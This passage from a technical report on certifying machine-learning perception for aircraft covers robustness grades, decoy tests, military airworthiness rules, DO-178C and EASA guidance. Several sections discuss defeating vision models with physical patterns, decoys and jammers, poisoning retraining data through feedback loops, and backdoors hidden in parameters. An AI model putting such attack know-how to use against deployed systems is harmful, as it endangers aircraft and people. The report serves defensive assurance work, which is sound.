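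**H3 requires the aircraft to limit the effects of a successful attack.** The R4 calculations need to change for deliberate attacks because they rely on how often sensors fail by chance. An attacker who sends a small plastic aircraft with a suitable pattern may defeat both the camera and the radar on every flight.

An attacker can also exploit the fallback. A surveillance drone that flies home whenever something dazzles its camera may be safe, but an enemy with a bright lamp can keep it out of a valley. An H3 entry should therefore record separately whether the aircraft stays safe and whether it can still complete its mission.

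### Why digital attacks need physical trials

In a digital test, the attacker edits the image file and can set every pixel exactly. A real attacker has to change the object or the light, and the change has to survive printing, weather, movement and the camera's processing.

Distance alone is enough to make many patterns ineffective. For the 4,096-pixel camera used in earlier sections, a pattern one metre wide covers 1.2 pixels at 3 km, so it can do little more than change the average colour of a spot. If the same pattern had to span 50 pixels to work, it would work only within about 70 metres. A surveillance camera with ten times the focal length would extend this to about 700 metres. A digital result is therefore weak evidence of the danger unless it includes the range and lens.

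Digital tests can also miss attacks. A pattern that looks harmless in visible light may reflect heat differently and change an infrared image, and shiny material may produce glare that the simulation left out. A sensible programme searches for attacks digitally, because this takes few resources, and then builds the most promising ones.

A trial of a printed pattern meant to hide a vehicle should vary distance, angle, sunlight and background. If the pattern fails in all of 30 independent passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 10%. That figure applies only to that pattern under the tested conditions, so a better print or a new design would need another trial.

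### A test design for decoys

Publishing the results of attack tests would show an enemy which attacks work, so public accounts are more likely to describe a test than its outcome. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives a detailed test design for a hypothetical target recogniser on an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. A neural network examines infrared images and reports vehicles, infrastructure and weapons to a human operator, who makes the decisions.

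The system must work in all seasons, by day and night, and must be robust against decoys. De Cacqueray and colleagues express these requirements as proportions of the data. Snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities each make up 20% of the ordinary data sets, 16% of the images contain no target, and 10% contain decoys. In a separate robustness test set, 40% of the images contain decoys. Every image has a record of whether it contains a decoy, so assessors can score the images with decoys separately.

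A test set in which 40% of the images contain decoys is more informative than one in which 10% do. In a set of 1,000 images, 400 rather than 100 would contain decoys. If the recogniser rejected all of them and the images were independent, the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate would be 0.75% instead of 3%. But if the 400 images showed only eight decoy designs, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a new design from the same source would be 31%. Even that bound might not hold for an enemy's decoys, since an enemy has no reason to use designs from that source.

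The example requirements set a minimum mean average precision for the recogniser but no limit on the share of decoys it may accept. They also omit jammed images, although de Cacqueray and colleagues name infrared jammers as a threat. With decoys in the training data too, this test would support H1 at most. For H2, an independent team would have to study the trained recogniser and build decoys to defeat it.

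The same engineers describe a camera that locates aircraft for a refuelling boom, and they call clouds and the boom itself adversarial examples. This usage obscures the difference between the two grades. Clouds may hide an aircraft, but they do not adapt when the detector improves, so tests with clouds belong under R2.

### Who approves a military aircraft

The target recogniser also shows how little airworthiness may depend on resistance to attack. De Cacqueray and colleagues place it at DAL E because its errors do not affect flight safety, so an enemy could fool it in every image without making the aircraft less airworthy. They still recommend the full learning assurance process because an unreliable recogniser would make the mission fail.

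European Union law excludes military and state aircraft from EASA's authority, so each country certifies its own. The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation between EU armed forces, hosts a forum of national authorities that has written common requirements and a handbook of certification criteria (EMACC). National authorities select from the handbook the criteria that apply to a new aircraft.

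Military authorities can also approve a design with a known shortfall. Under the process described in the US Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, engineers compare the design with the agreed criteria, assess the hazards from any it fails to meet, and pass the result to an official with authority to accept the risk. If the official accepts it, a flight authorisation can follow.

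This allows commanders to weigh performance against danger. Suppose a new enemy decoy would make 10% of missions fail with the existing recogniser. An update might reduce this to 2%, but nobody has checked how it affects the rest of the aircraft's software. A commander might accept the update for an urgent operation and refuse it for training flights. These decisions are reasonable only if the commander knows which evidence is missing, which a profile of R and H grades could show on one page.

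### The British notice and directive

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), regulatory notice RN/2025/04, sets out the British authority's position in five pages of guidance and introduces no new rule. For early uses of machine learning, the authority recommends supervised learning (training on examples with correct answers) with large, high-quality data sets. After training, the model should stay fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain. Developers should also design the system's architecture to reduce the network's criticality, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques. A system that adapts during use would face "significant certification challenges".

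These recommendations match parts of R1 and R4. The authority also asks for clear performance targets, demonstrated with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, which resembles R2. It sets no figures. Instead, the applicant for a certified aircraft raises a Military Certification Review Item, a document in which the two sides agree on the approach to assurance. The authority refers applicants to four sources:

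- EASA's roadmap for artificial intelligence and the accompanying guidance on machine learning
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a learned component
- the process standard under development by the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE
- the objectives for autonomous systems from SCSC

None of the four comes from a military authority. The notice also leaves deliberate attack almost entirely to other documents. A footnote on existing assurance frameworks lists two aviation security standards, DO-326B and DO-356A. These deal with unauthorised electronic interference, so they don't clearly cover an attack such as a pattern painted on a lorry.

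The Military Aviation Authority says that where AI replaces an existing method, it may be appropriate to show that performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent". A detector could match the existing method on average and still find nothing in haze, so assessors should compare the two methods under each condition separately.

The authority recognises that nobody can test every foreseeable condition. It expects applicants to acknowledge that the system may behave unexpectedly, to limit the consequences, and to keep looking for evidence against their safety case once the system is in service. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, the measures might include a manual override or a "kill" switch.

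The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, has more force and a wider scope. It applies to all British defence projects that include AI, from logistics software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The ministry admits that many of the supporting tools are still in development, and calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot yet comply has to understand the risk and plan how it will comply.

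The directive covers deliberate attack. The law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, lists a "Secure by Design" approach to adversarial threats, continuous monitoring, and evidence of where suppliers' data came from. The ministry refuses to publish a list of acceptable systems because compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system rather than on what the system does. This is consistent with the rule that an R level applies to one model in one function.

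Defence organisations differ in how well they can carry out such assessments. In a briefing paper on British defence and security, Imperial College London found both early adopters and organisations just starting work on AI assurance, and attributed the differences partly to technical skills and testing capabilities. Practical advice is increasing, and Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners in 2026 to support the directive.

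### Comparing suppliers in the AI Model Arena

The Defence AI Centre has also built a shared test platform, the AI Model Arena, with Advai. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*. Reporting robustness and security separately is similar to separating the R and H grades.

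The Ministry of Defence's September 2026 notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, opened a competition for object detection on autonomous ground-warfare drones that operate in swarms. Suppliers submit models, which the ministry assesses on performance rather than on suppliers' promises. The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The second, with more representative data and closer contact with users, was to follow from 14 to 30 October, and the third in early 2027. The notice sets no pass marks and does not mention testing the models against deliberate attack.

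In a large competition, luck is likely to inflate the winning score. Suppose 100 detectors all have a true recall of 80%, and the platform tests each on 500 objects. If the results are independent, the best score will be about 84.5% by chance alone. The ministry should therefore retest the winners on new data before relying on their scores. The performance feedback that suppliers receive helps them improve, but it can also let them tune their models to the hidden test set.

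Advai's stated business is breaking AI rather than making it, which helps its independence as an assessor. But DASA also credits the company with a system that automatically retrains models in the field. If a supplier used that system, someone other than Advai should assess the retrained models.

### European and German work on adapting civil guidance

Besides the readiness levels discussed earlier, the TAID Working Group report identifies existing regulations and standards, sets out requirements for trusted military AI, recommends research and lays a foundation for future standards, according to de Cacqueray and colleagues. EU defence ministries approved the text on 9 December 2024, according to a Dutch university catalogue entry for the European Defence Agency's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025). Their approval gives the report political weight but does not make it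 an airworthiness rule.

The annexes deal with attacks more directly. The agency's risk guideline covers attacks on neural networks, and the European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples* (2025) has a section on commercial and open-source tools for assessing them. Such tools suit H1 because they give developers a repeatable set of known attacks. They are only a starting point for H2, because an attacker can download the same tools and improve on them.

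In her master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) examines whether civil guidance can serve military aircraft. She notes that military standardisation has lagged behind civil efforts. She applies the civil approach to a camera that guides aerial refuelling, analyses the gaps and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. Such an agreement could let allies recognise each other's evidence, although they would still need to agree on which attacks to test.

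Capdevila Llompart is also one of the three Airbus engineers, so the later paper continues her work rather than independently confirming it. De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the draft civil process is highly relevant to both of their military cases. However, their evidence comes only from writing requirements. They trained no model and excluded information security. The exercise supports reusing the civil process for R1 and R2 but leaves the H grades largely unresolved.

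### American airworthiness and test guidance

In the United States, separate documents set the rules for permission to fly and for testing in combat conditions. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Bulletin-130* explains the certification basis, the criteria against which engineers assess an aircraft. Engineers normally take these criteria from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, and adapt them to the aircraft.

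The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), advisory AA-22-02, warns that neural networks and similar functions typically do not meet all the expectations in Section 15 of the handbook, which covers computers and software. A programme office may have to devise a special architecture and its own adapted criteria, and should consult the airworthiness experts early. The two-page advisory does not discuss attack or offer criteria to fill the gap. The consultancy Dayton Aerospace still lists it as current in its *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*.

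The advisory puts neural networks in the same category as adaptive and "non-deterministic" algorithms. This is misleading for a frozen detector, which normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. However, nobody can predict its answer to every new image. This difference affects which evidence to collect, because repeating one test a thousand times would reveal very little about a frozen model.

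The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a much more detailed testing rule, Manual 5000.101, which requires realistic survivability tests to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction (DoD, 2024). Evasion means deceiving the system during use, and interrogation means querying it to obtain information. The manual defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI, which is ordinary data analysis. Security specialists normally use the word for stealing a model or its training data, and testers will have to assume that this is the intended meaning.

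The wording is weaker for tests of the model by itself, where testers "may" evaluate performance under adversarial attack. The requirement therefore applies to the system in a realistic threat environment, which is the right place for H3 evidence. However, a developer could reach that stage before learning of a weakness that a laboratory attack would have exposed. The manual covers mainly supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

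DoD also separates test data into two sets. Developers and testers share one so that they measure the model consistently. Testers keep the other secret from the developers, and it must include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. This second set fits the independence rule for R2 well. DoD does not set a universal miss rate, confidence level or number of examples, so each programme has to set its own.

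DoD instructions and manuals state what a programme has to do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre. The guidebooks include DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion for autonomous systems, which DoD (2025) completed that September.

| Document | Binding? | Attack covered? | Levels defined? |
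|---|---|---|---|
| Military Aviation Authority, RN/2025/04 | No, guidance | Only through security standards in a footnote | None |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | Yes, where it says "must" | Yes, as part of security | No robustness scale in its contents list |
| TAID Working Group report and annexes | No | Yes, in the annexes on risk and tools | Readiness Levels 0 to 9, but no grade for robustness |
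| de Cacqueray and colleagues | No, research | Decoys and jamming; information security excluded | DALs only |
| US Air Force, AA-22-02 | No, advice | No | None |
| DoD, Manual 5000.101 | Yes, though officials can approve exceptions | Yes, compulsory in survivability tests | None for robustness; a risk assessment sets the amount of testing |

In both Britain and the United States, the airworthiness document is advisory and barely mentions attack, which is covered by a separate, binding document. An aircraft could therefore satisfy its airworthiness authority with an H0 detector. This may be acceptable for a target recogniser at DAL E, but it would be dangerous for a camera that keeps an uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic, because an attack could cause a collision.

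### When the test data are secret

Military secrecy makes it harder to reach even R1. A customer may be unable to tell the developer where an aircraft will fly or which threats it will meet. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that the operational design domain may then be incomplete or wrong, so the developer trains and tests the model for the wrong conditions. Secrecy also reduces the supply of real images.

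One proposal is to involve the customer in training and use synthetic images to fill the gaps. The customer could then add secret conditions without giving the developer the full list. But if the same officials help train the model and later assess it, the assessment is not independent. Keeping it independent would require two teams with security clearance, one for training and one for assessment.

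Under DoD's approach, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data, which the testers then withhold from the developer. This works well for final acceptance, but a developer who learns only that the detector failed may not know what to repair. Testers could describe the type of failure and provide a few similar images, then replace the affected part of the withheld data.

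The assessors also need access to the supplier's material. DoD wants contracts to give them access to training data, model parameters and training methods. British contracts may provide less access. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that under JSP 936 contract teams should consider access to data, algorithms and models, but that the ministry's standard conditions were built around patents, designs and technical documents. Without the right to inspect a model, independent attackers may be limited to black-box tests, and an H2 grade based on those tests would overstate what they had examined.

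The grades themselves may need protection. An enemy who read an entry such as "R2 in visibility above 5 km" would know to wait for haze. Publishing "R2" alone would break the rule that every level must be stated with its conditions. The complete entry should stay in the classified file, and the public should see either a version that the authority has checked for harmful detail or no grade.

### When the model changes every week

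De Cacqueray and colleagues share Thales's concern that enemy tactics can change faster than certification allows. They expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones and suggest adjusting the draft civil process to allow this. They consider two ways to update a model: retraining it on the ground and having it approved again, or letting it learn in service. Learning in service conflicts with the Military Aviation Authority's preference for fixed models.

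Frequent updates use up test data. If each test of a 1% miss rate needs 300 encounters and assessors never reuse them, weekly updates would need 15,600 new encounters a year. DoD asks testers to automate as much of the work as possible, which makes the tests faster but doesn't supply new encounters. It also requires programmes to define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. New sensors, new data and changes in the threat are all reasons to measure performance again.

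Assessors could use an automated test on older data to check quickly that an update had not damaged performance in familiar conditions, and a small, fresh dataset to test the update against the new threat. DoD also asks testers to support a return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems, but this is useful only if the earlier version can still cope with the threat.

Retraining on images collected in service gives attackers another opening. The European Defence Agency's annex on frameworks warns of hidden feedback loops, in which a system influences its own future training data. An enemy could exploit such a loop by showing the aircraft misleading objects so that the next model learns to ignore a real target. Someone has to check the new images before training, which will limit how fast the model can be updated.

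How quickly an authority can approve model updates depends on what the model does. If a target recogniser only advises an operator, and engineers have shown that its software cannot disturb the flight controls, weekly updates put the mission at risk but leave the airworthiness case largely intact. An authority cannot approve updates as quickly for a traffic detector that triggers avoidance manoeuvres, because it must reassess the R4 evidence for each new version.

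## How the levels relate to DO-178C and its companion standards

A developer who has gathered evidence for the R levels must still satisfy the standards that authorities already recognise. For airborne software the main one is DO-178C, which dates from 2011, before neural networks were widely used for image analysis.

### Objectives, tracing and coverage

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are statements that the developer must show to be true, such as "High-level requirements are accurate and consistent". The DAL determines how many objectives apply and how many of them need a check by someone other than the author. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools, gives these totals:

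| DAL | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Other summaries agree on the objectives but list three fewer independent checks at every level from A to D, probably because they classify the same three objectives differently. The largest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. Moving from B to A adds only two objectives but 12 independent checks.

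At DAL D, developers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and test the finished program against them. From DAL C upwards, they must also write and check low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Suppose a conventional program alerts the pilot when an approaching aircraft is within 2 km. The high-level requirement states this rule, the low-level requirement gives the comparison and its variables, and a few lines of code implement it. Developers record the links between both levels of requirements, the code and the tests in both directions, so that they can find requirements nobody has programmed and code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

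Structural coverage provides a second check. Developers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure which parts of the code these tests exercised. For the rule "alert if the distance is below 2 km and the aircraft is approaching", the demands grow with the DAL:

- **DAL C, statement coverage:** every statement runs at least once, so one test that triggers the alert may be enough.
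- **DAL B, decision coverage:** the tests must also include a case without an alert.
- **DAL A, modified condition/decision coverage:** the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the distance condition true and one with only the approach condition true.

Code that no test has reached may mean a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody intended.

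### The companion standards

Engineers set the DAL before software development starts, using two SAE documents. ARP4761 describes the safety assessment, and ARP4754 describes how to turn its results into requirements, an architecture and a DAL for each part. DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, point out that ARP4754 treats each component as a closed box, so an applicant can still meet the standard's objectives when a component contains a neural network. The safety assessment is more difficult. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a model that must recognise an object with 98% probability, which can meet this requirement and still be wrong 2% of the time without any programming mistake. In their view, engineers can design the aircraft to tolerate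 the 2%, which fits the present standards. Or they can enter the model's failure rate in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures, which would require new rules. The calculations for R4 use a fault tree in this way, so they go beyond the present standards.

Hardware limits the choice of network. Luettig and colleagues ran a small network as ordinary software on an approved type of aircraft computer, where it had to fit into one megabyte. The *AVOIDDS* detector has 11.2 million parameters and needs about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A detector of that size may need a special processor. Putting this processor inside a shared aircraft computer means certifying the modified computer again, typically to DAL A. A separate box needs only the DAL of the function it serves, but its designers still have to deal with manufacturers' reluctance to disclose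 how their processors work.

### Where a trained network breaks the scheme

An engineer can find the line of code that compares a distance with 2 km. Nobody can identify which parameters recognise a glider, because training adjusts all of them together and the same parameter may affect the response to gliders, clouds and runway lights. Developers can correctly trace the code that multiplies inputs by parameters to a requirement for matrix multiplication, but that link doesn't show how gliders are recognised.

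Structural coverage fails for a related reason. A network's code repeats a short sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code. Decision coverage adds little because the main branch is often the function max(0, h). A single photograph will normally produce both positive and negative values of h across thousands of units. If every parameter were zero, the detector would give the same answer for every image, yet statement coverage of the matrix multiplication would still be 100%.

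Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting active units in the network instead of lines of code. According to Luettig and colleagues, studies have found that this does not cover behaviour as line counts do for ordinary programs. Coverage also can't reveal a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour is in the parameters and needs no extra code.

### What still applies

Much of DO-178C works as well for a network as for any other program. Configuration control does, for example, but it must cover the training images, labels and training settings as well as the code. Ordinary version-control tools handle large image collections badly, so Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, kept the images on a server and version-controlled a small text file that refers to them.

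Timing can be easier to analyse for a neural network than for ordinary software, because a network of fixed size usually performs the same number of multiplications for every image. But the step that merges overlapping boxes takes longer when there are more candidates, so timing tests need crowded images. The worst-case time is also harder to establish on processors that have several cores or predict which instruction comes next.

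Developers also have to show that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested in the laboratory. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A network performs millions of sums, and a compiler or a different processor may change the order of the additions.

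Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to control this error. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the answer of the trained model and f₂ the answer on the aircraft's computer. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

If the trained model's error is below its limit, the margin is available for rounding. The first test case, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, had a largest error of 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which would leave a margin of 0.45. Other accuracy measures left less, and the tightest allowed a difference of only 0.008. The second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, had a limit of 0.015.

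| Number format | Largest difference, weight | Within 0.008? | Largest difference, loads | Within 0.015? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer, server | 0.0004 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer, server | 0.002 | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| 12-bit integer, server | 0.02 | No | 0.03 | No |

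The second network is marked as failing with 14-bit integers, but the printed difference is within the limit, so an assessor would need the unrounded value. The weight results come from 4,288 samples. If these were independent, a test in which none exceeded the limit would support a claim that at most 0.07% of similar inputs exceed it.

Neither network processes images. In an object detector, a tiny numerical difference can turn a correct detection into a missed one. If the true box is 13 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 4.3 pixels to one side, their overlap (intersection over union) is 0.503, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At 4.4 pixels the overlap is 0.494, which fails. Valot and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating average precision after moving every corner of the box by the largest possible difference in the unfavourable direction.

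### The documents of 2021

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint working group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning. Its first major publication was *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021). It reviews the software, hardware and system standards, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning project and outlines what a new standard would need. It is an information report, not a means of compliance. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, it identifies gaps and possible approaches but does not discuss individual objectives in detail.

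A month earlier, a French group published the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The group brought together engineers from aviation, railways and car making, along with the French defence procurement agency. They trace the conflict with existing practice to two features of machine learning: training involves chance, and data rather than instructions determine most of the behaviour. From these they develop seven challenges. Data quality and representativeness corresponds to R1, probabilistic assessment to R2, robustness to R2 and R3, verifiability mainly to R3, and resilience to R4. The other two, explainability and specifiability (being able to write down what the system should do), affect every level.

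The white paper is of little use for R5 or the H grades, because the group covered maintenance only marginally and excluded cybersecurity. The group also left out most implementation questions, which Valot and colleagues later took up.

### The argument for low-criticality systems

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, took a more optimistic view in 2021. They argued that a developer can meet every applicable objective for a DAL D network without any new standard. The argument has four steps:

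1. Engineers train the network during system development, before the software process begins, and it does not learn in service.
2. The software team receives the trained network as a finished design, so the network itself takes the place of the low-level requirements.
3. Written requirements for the network serve as the high-level requirements.
4. DAL D has no objectives for tracing or verifying low-level requirements, so the fact that nobody can trace the parameters does not matter.

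The fourth step is correct, so the argument depends on whether an authority accepts the first three. The second step has a precedent in DO-331, the supplement for model-based development, under which engineers draw a design as a diagram and generate code from it. The similarity is limited, because an engineer can read the diagram and explain each block. EASA requires an applicant who replaces a review with simulation to justify in detail how the simulation fully satisfies each objective. This requirement hardly affects the argument at DAL D, where few objectives concern the design, but it makes the argument harder to defend at DAL C.

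How to classify the network's parameters is a more immediate problem. DO-178C has a category called parameter data items, for files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Even at DAL D, developers must show that such a file is correct and complete by verifying all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network and so rule out the category, but Luettig and colleagues put their network's parameters in it. An authority that agreed with Luettig and colleagues would undermine the argument, although the classification does not change the network or its behaviour.

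Another weak point is the DAL D objective for robustness. Conventional tests give a program abnormal inputs, such as a missing message or an impossible altitude. A frozen camera frame would be a good test of this kind, but haze is different because every pixel in a hazy image has a valid value. Unless the written requirements mention haze, a team could meet the objective without testing in haze.

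Luettig and colleagues' network, for example, identifies the colour of an aircraft's lights from electrical measurements. It made no errors on its training and validation data, but it assigned a colour to every motor and every empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence. The team found this only because someone had thought to test a motor. They then added a second network to reject unfamiliar devices.

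The argument shows that DO-178C can accommodate a DAL D network, but not that the network performs well. DAL D also has no rule for how many images a test needs. The low DAL may be reasonable for a display that only helps the pilot look for traffic, but an assessor should still ask for the evidence of R1 and R2.

### Extending the argument to DAL C

*Runway Sign Classifier* extends the approach to a camera that reads airport signs and warns a crew about to cross a holding position without permission. Of the 23 objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D, the paper reports meeting 14 directly and four by testing the model instead of the code on the target computer. It justifies the other five by the system's architecture, but its detailed table supports this for only four. There, the paper recommends conventional analysis for the fifth, which concerns how software components exchange data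 and control, and notes that the study did not include work on source code.

The architecture has two different networks, trained by different people on images from different simulators. A monitor suppresses the output unless both networks report the same sign and their bounding boxes overlap by at least 0.32. On this basis, the team assigns each network DAL D and claims DAL C for the system.

This arrangement catches many disagreements but has two weaknesses. First, the overlap threshold is generous, because two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. Second, the monitor has nothing to compare if both networks miss the same sign. Fog could easily cause this, and the aircraft could then enter a runway without a warning. Luettig and colleagues question whether the usual DAL reduction applies to networks, since nobody has proved that two of them fail independently.

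The data also show that DAL C compliance and R2 can be far apart. Dmitriev and colleagues link each data requirement to the images that satisfy it, which is useful tracing for R1. Their table lists 552 images, 48 of which show snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and the detector missed no signs, they would support no stronger claim than a miss rate of at most 6% in snow. The tracing also makes it easy to notice that the counts for fair weather, rain, snow and fog add up to 480, so either 72 images have no weather label or the table is incomplete.

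### A crosswalk from R0 to R5

The existing standards partly cover every level above R0. The matches below are illustrative, and no authority has approved them.

| Level | Existing material that helps | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | DO-178C tests against a written accuracy requirement | No rule for the number or choice of images |
| R1 | ARP4754 for checking requirements; DO-200B for handling aeronautical data | No objective for whether training data cover the operating conditions |
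| R2 | DO-178C tests with normal and abnormal inputs | No confidence level, sample size or separate error rate for each condition |
| R3 | DO-333, the supplement on formal methods | No agreed perturbation sets, and tools that cannot yet handle full-size detectors |
| R4 | ARP4754 for architecture; ARP4761 for fault trees and shared causes | No agreed way to include a network's miss rate or show that two networks are independent |
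| R5 | DO-178C for configuration control; EASA's rules on modified software | No objective for detecting drift in images or error rates |

DO-200B appears for R1 because Durand and colleagues suggest extending it to training data. It would help developers protect the data from corruption, but uncorrupted data can still lack images of conditions such as haze.

For R2, aviation has a precedent outside these standards. Luettig and colleagues describe EASA's rules for landing in poor visibility, which accept statistical evidence from flight tests. One method requires at least 46 successful approaches, with 90% confidence. By the formula used earlier, 46 approaches without a failure support a failure rate of at most 4.9%. Authorities are therefore familiar with such evidence, but they have not yet decided how to apply it to learned perception, where conditions vary much more than on an approach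 guided by a radio beam.

For R5, EASA requires an analysis of how any modification affects approved software and what developers must test again. For a conventional program, the analysis may show that a change affects only one function. After retraining a model, developers will usually have to conclude that any output may have changed, which supports the rule that R2 and R3 lapse.

None of the R levels explicitly requires correct code or timely outputs. A detector could reach R3 in a laboratory and still produce its warnings too late on the aircraft. Rounding can also invalidate a proof. A difference of 0.003 on the aircraft's computer doesn't affect a proof that an output exceeds its threshold by at least 0.1, but it invalidates one with a margin of only 0.001. Every R level above R0 should therefore name the computer on which the evidence is valid, and DO-178C is the natural source of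 that evidence.

### Why a DAL is not a maturity level

Developers use a DAL to determine how much they must show and a maturity level to record how much they have shown. For example, the sign reader's developers assign DAL D if it only informs the pilot, DAL C if it triggers a warning or automatic braking, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxies by itself. The same network could have the same test results in all three cases, so its R level for the same conditions would be based on the same error rates. Better results in fog could raise the R level but would not change the DAL.

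No published proposal appears to connect the two by setting a minimum R level for each DAL. Luettig and colleagues come close by letting the quantity and depth of evidence vary with the DAL, but they define no levels. Sridhar and colleagues propose an "Assurance Profile" for low-criticality systems. They compare it to a nutrition label, which lists what a product contains so that buyers can decide what is acceptable.

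The obvious scheme would require R1 for DAL D, R2 for DAL C, R3 for DAL B and R4 for DAL A. It has several faults:

- R1 sets no limit on errors, so a DAL D display could miss every aircraft in haze.
- R2 has no fixed threshold, so a detector with a low required recall could qualify for DAL C.
- R3 would demand a mathematical bound at DAL B even if a simple, reliable monitor made it unnecessary.
- A good architecture can lower the DAL of a network inside the system, as in the sign reader. The scheme would then demand less evidence about the network, although R4 needs its error rates to show that the architecture works.

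A better rule would derive the thresholds from the safety assessment. For the traffic detector in the earlier examples, the whole system can miss 1 encounter in 1,000 and still meet the target for a major failure. The designers could allow the network to miss 1 in 100 and require the rest of the aircraft to contain 90% of those misses, after accounting for causes that could make both fail. The required profile would state both figures for each condition. The DAL would still determine how rigorously the developers must write and check the software.

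Even a detector that meets this profile earns no certification credit from its R level. EASA expects the applicant to satisfy all the DO-178C objectives for the assigned software level, or to obtain approval for an alternative. "R3" is not one of those objectives, and the assessor who awarded it may have no authority from EASA. However, the evidence behind the R level can earn credit. Tests by an independent team might support an objective for verifying requirements, and a proof might support one under DO-333. In each case, the applicant has to name the objective, explain how the evidence satisfies it and obtain the authority's agreement.

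## How the levels relate to new aviation guidance on machine learning

EASA has gone furthest in filling the gaps that DO-178C leaves for learned models. Its concept paper on machine learning lists objectives for applicants and, for some objectives, methods the agency expects to accept. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA says the objectives are usable but are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

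Applicants already have to take the paper seriously because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the civil counterpart of the British military document described earlier. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reports that certification projects were already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product when existing rules do not cover a new feature.

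### The four building blocks

EASA divides its trustworthiness framework into four building blocks:

- **Trustworthiness analysis.** The applicant describes the users, their tasks and the operating conditions, assigns an AI Level, and assesses safety, information security and ethics.
- **AI assurance.** This block contains learning assurance, along with the technical explanations that engineers and accident investigators need.
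- **Human factors.** The applicant shows that users receive suitable explanations during operation, that people and the system share the work sensibly, and that both can cope with errors and failures.
- **AI safety risk mitigation.** The applicant decides whether the uncertainty left over from the other work calls for another layer of protection, such as a monitor.

The evidence for R1 to R3 falls mainly under AI assurance. Evidence for R4 comes from the safety assessment and risk mitigation. R5 builds on a continuing safety assessment that the applicant must plan before approval. A supplier who has completed the AI assurance block may therefore have shown very little about what happens to the aircraft when the detector misses an intruder.

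Issue 02 is also uneven in its detail. Learning assurance takes up about 38 pages, the safety assessment takes up 11, and risk mitigation takes up two. An applicant will find far more guidance on training data than on choosing a monitor.

EASA uses a separate scale for information security objectives. This is a useful precedent for keeping the H grade separate from the R levels, although EASA's scale sets how much work an applicant must do and doesn't grade how well a system withstands attack.

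### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They write increasingly detailed requirements down the left side, then verify the product up the right side, from its smallest parts to the whole system. For learned models, EASA adds a second V, making a W. One V covers data and training, and the other covers the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's computer.

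For a traffic detector, the process would run as follows:

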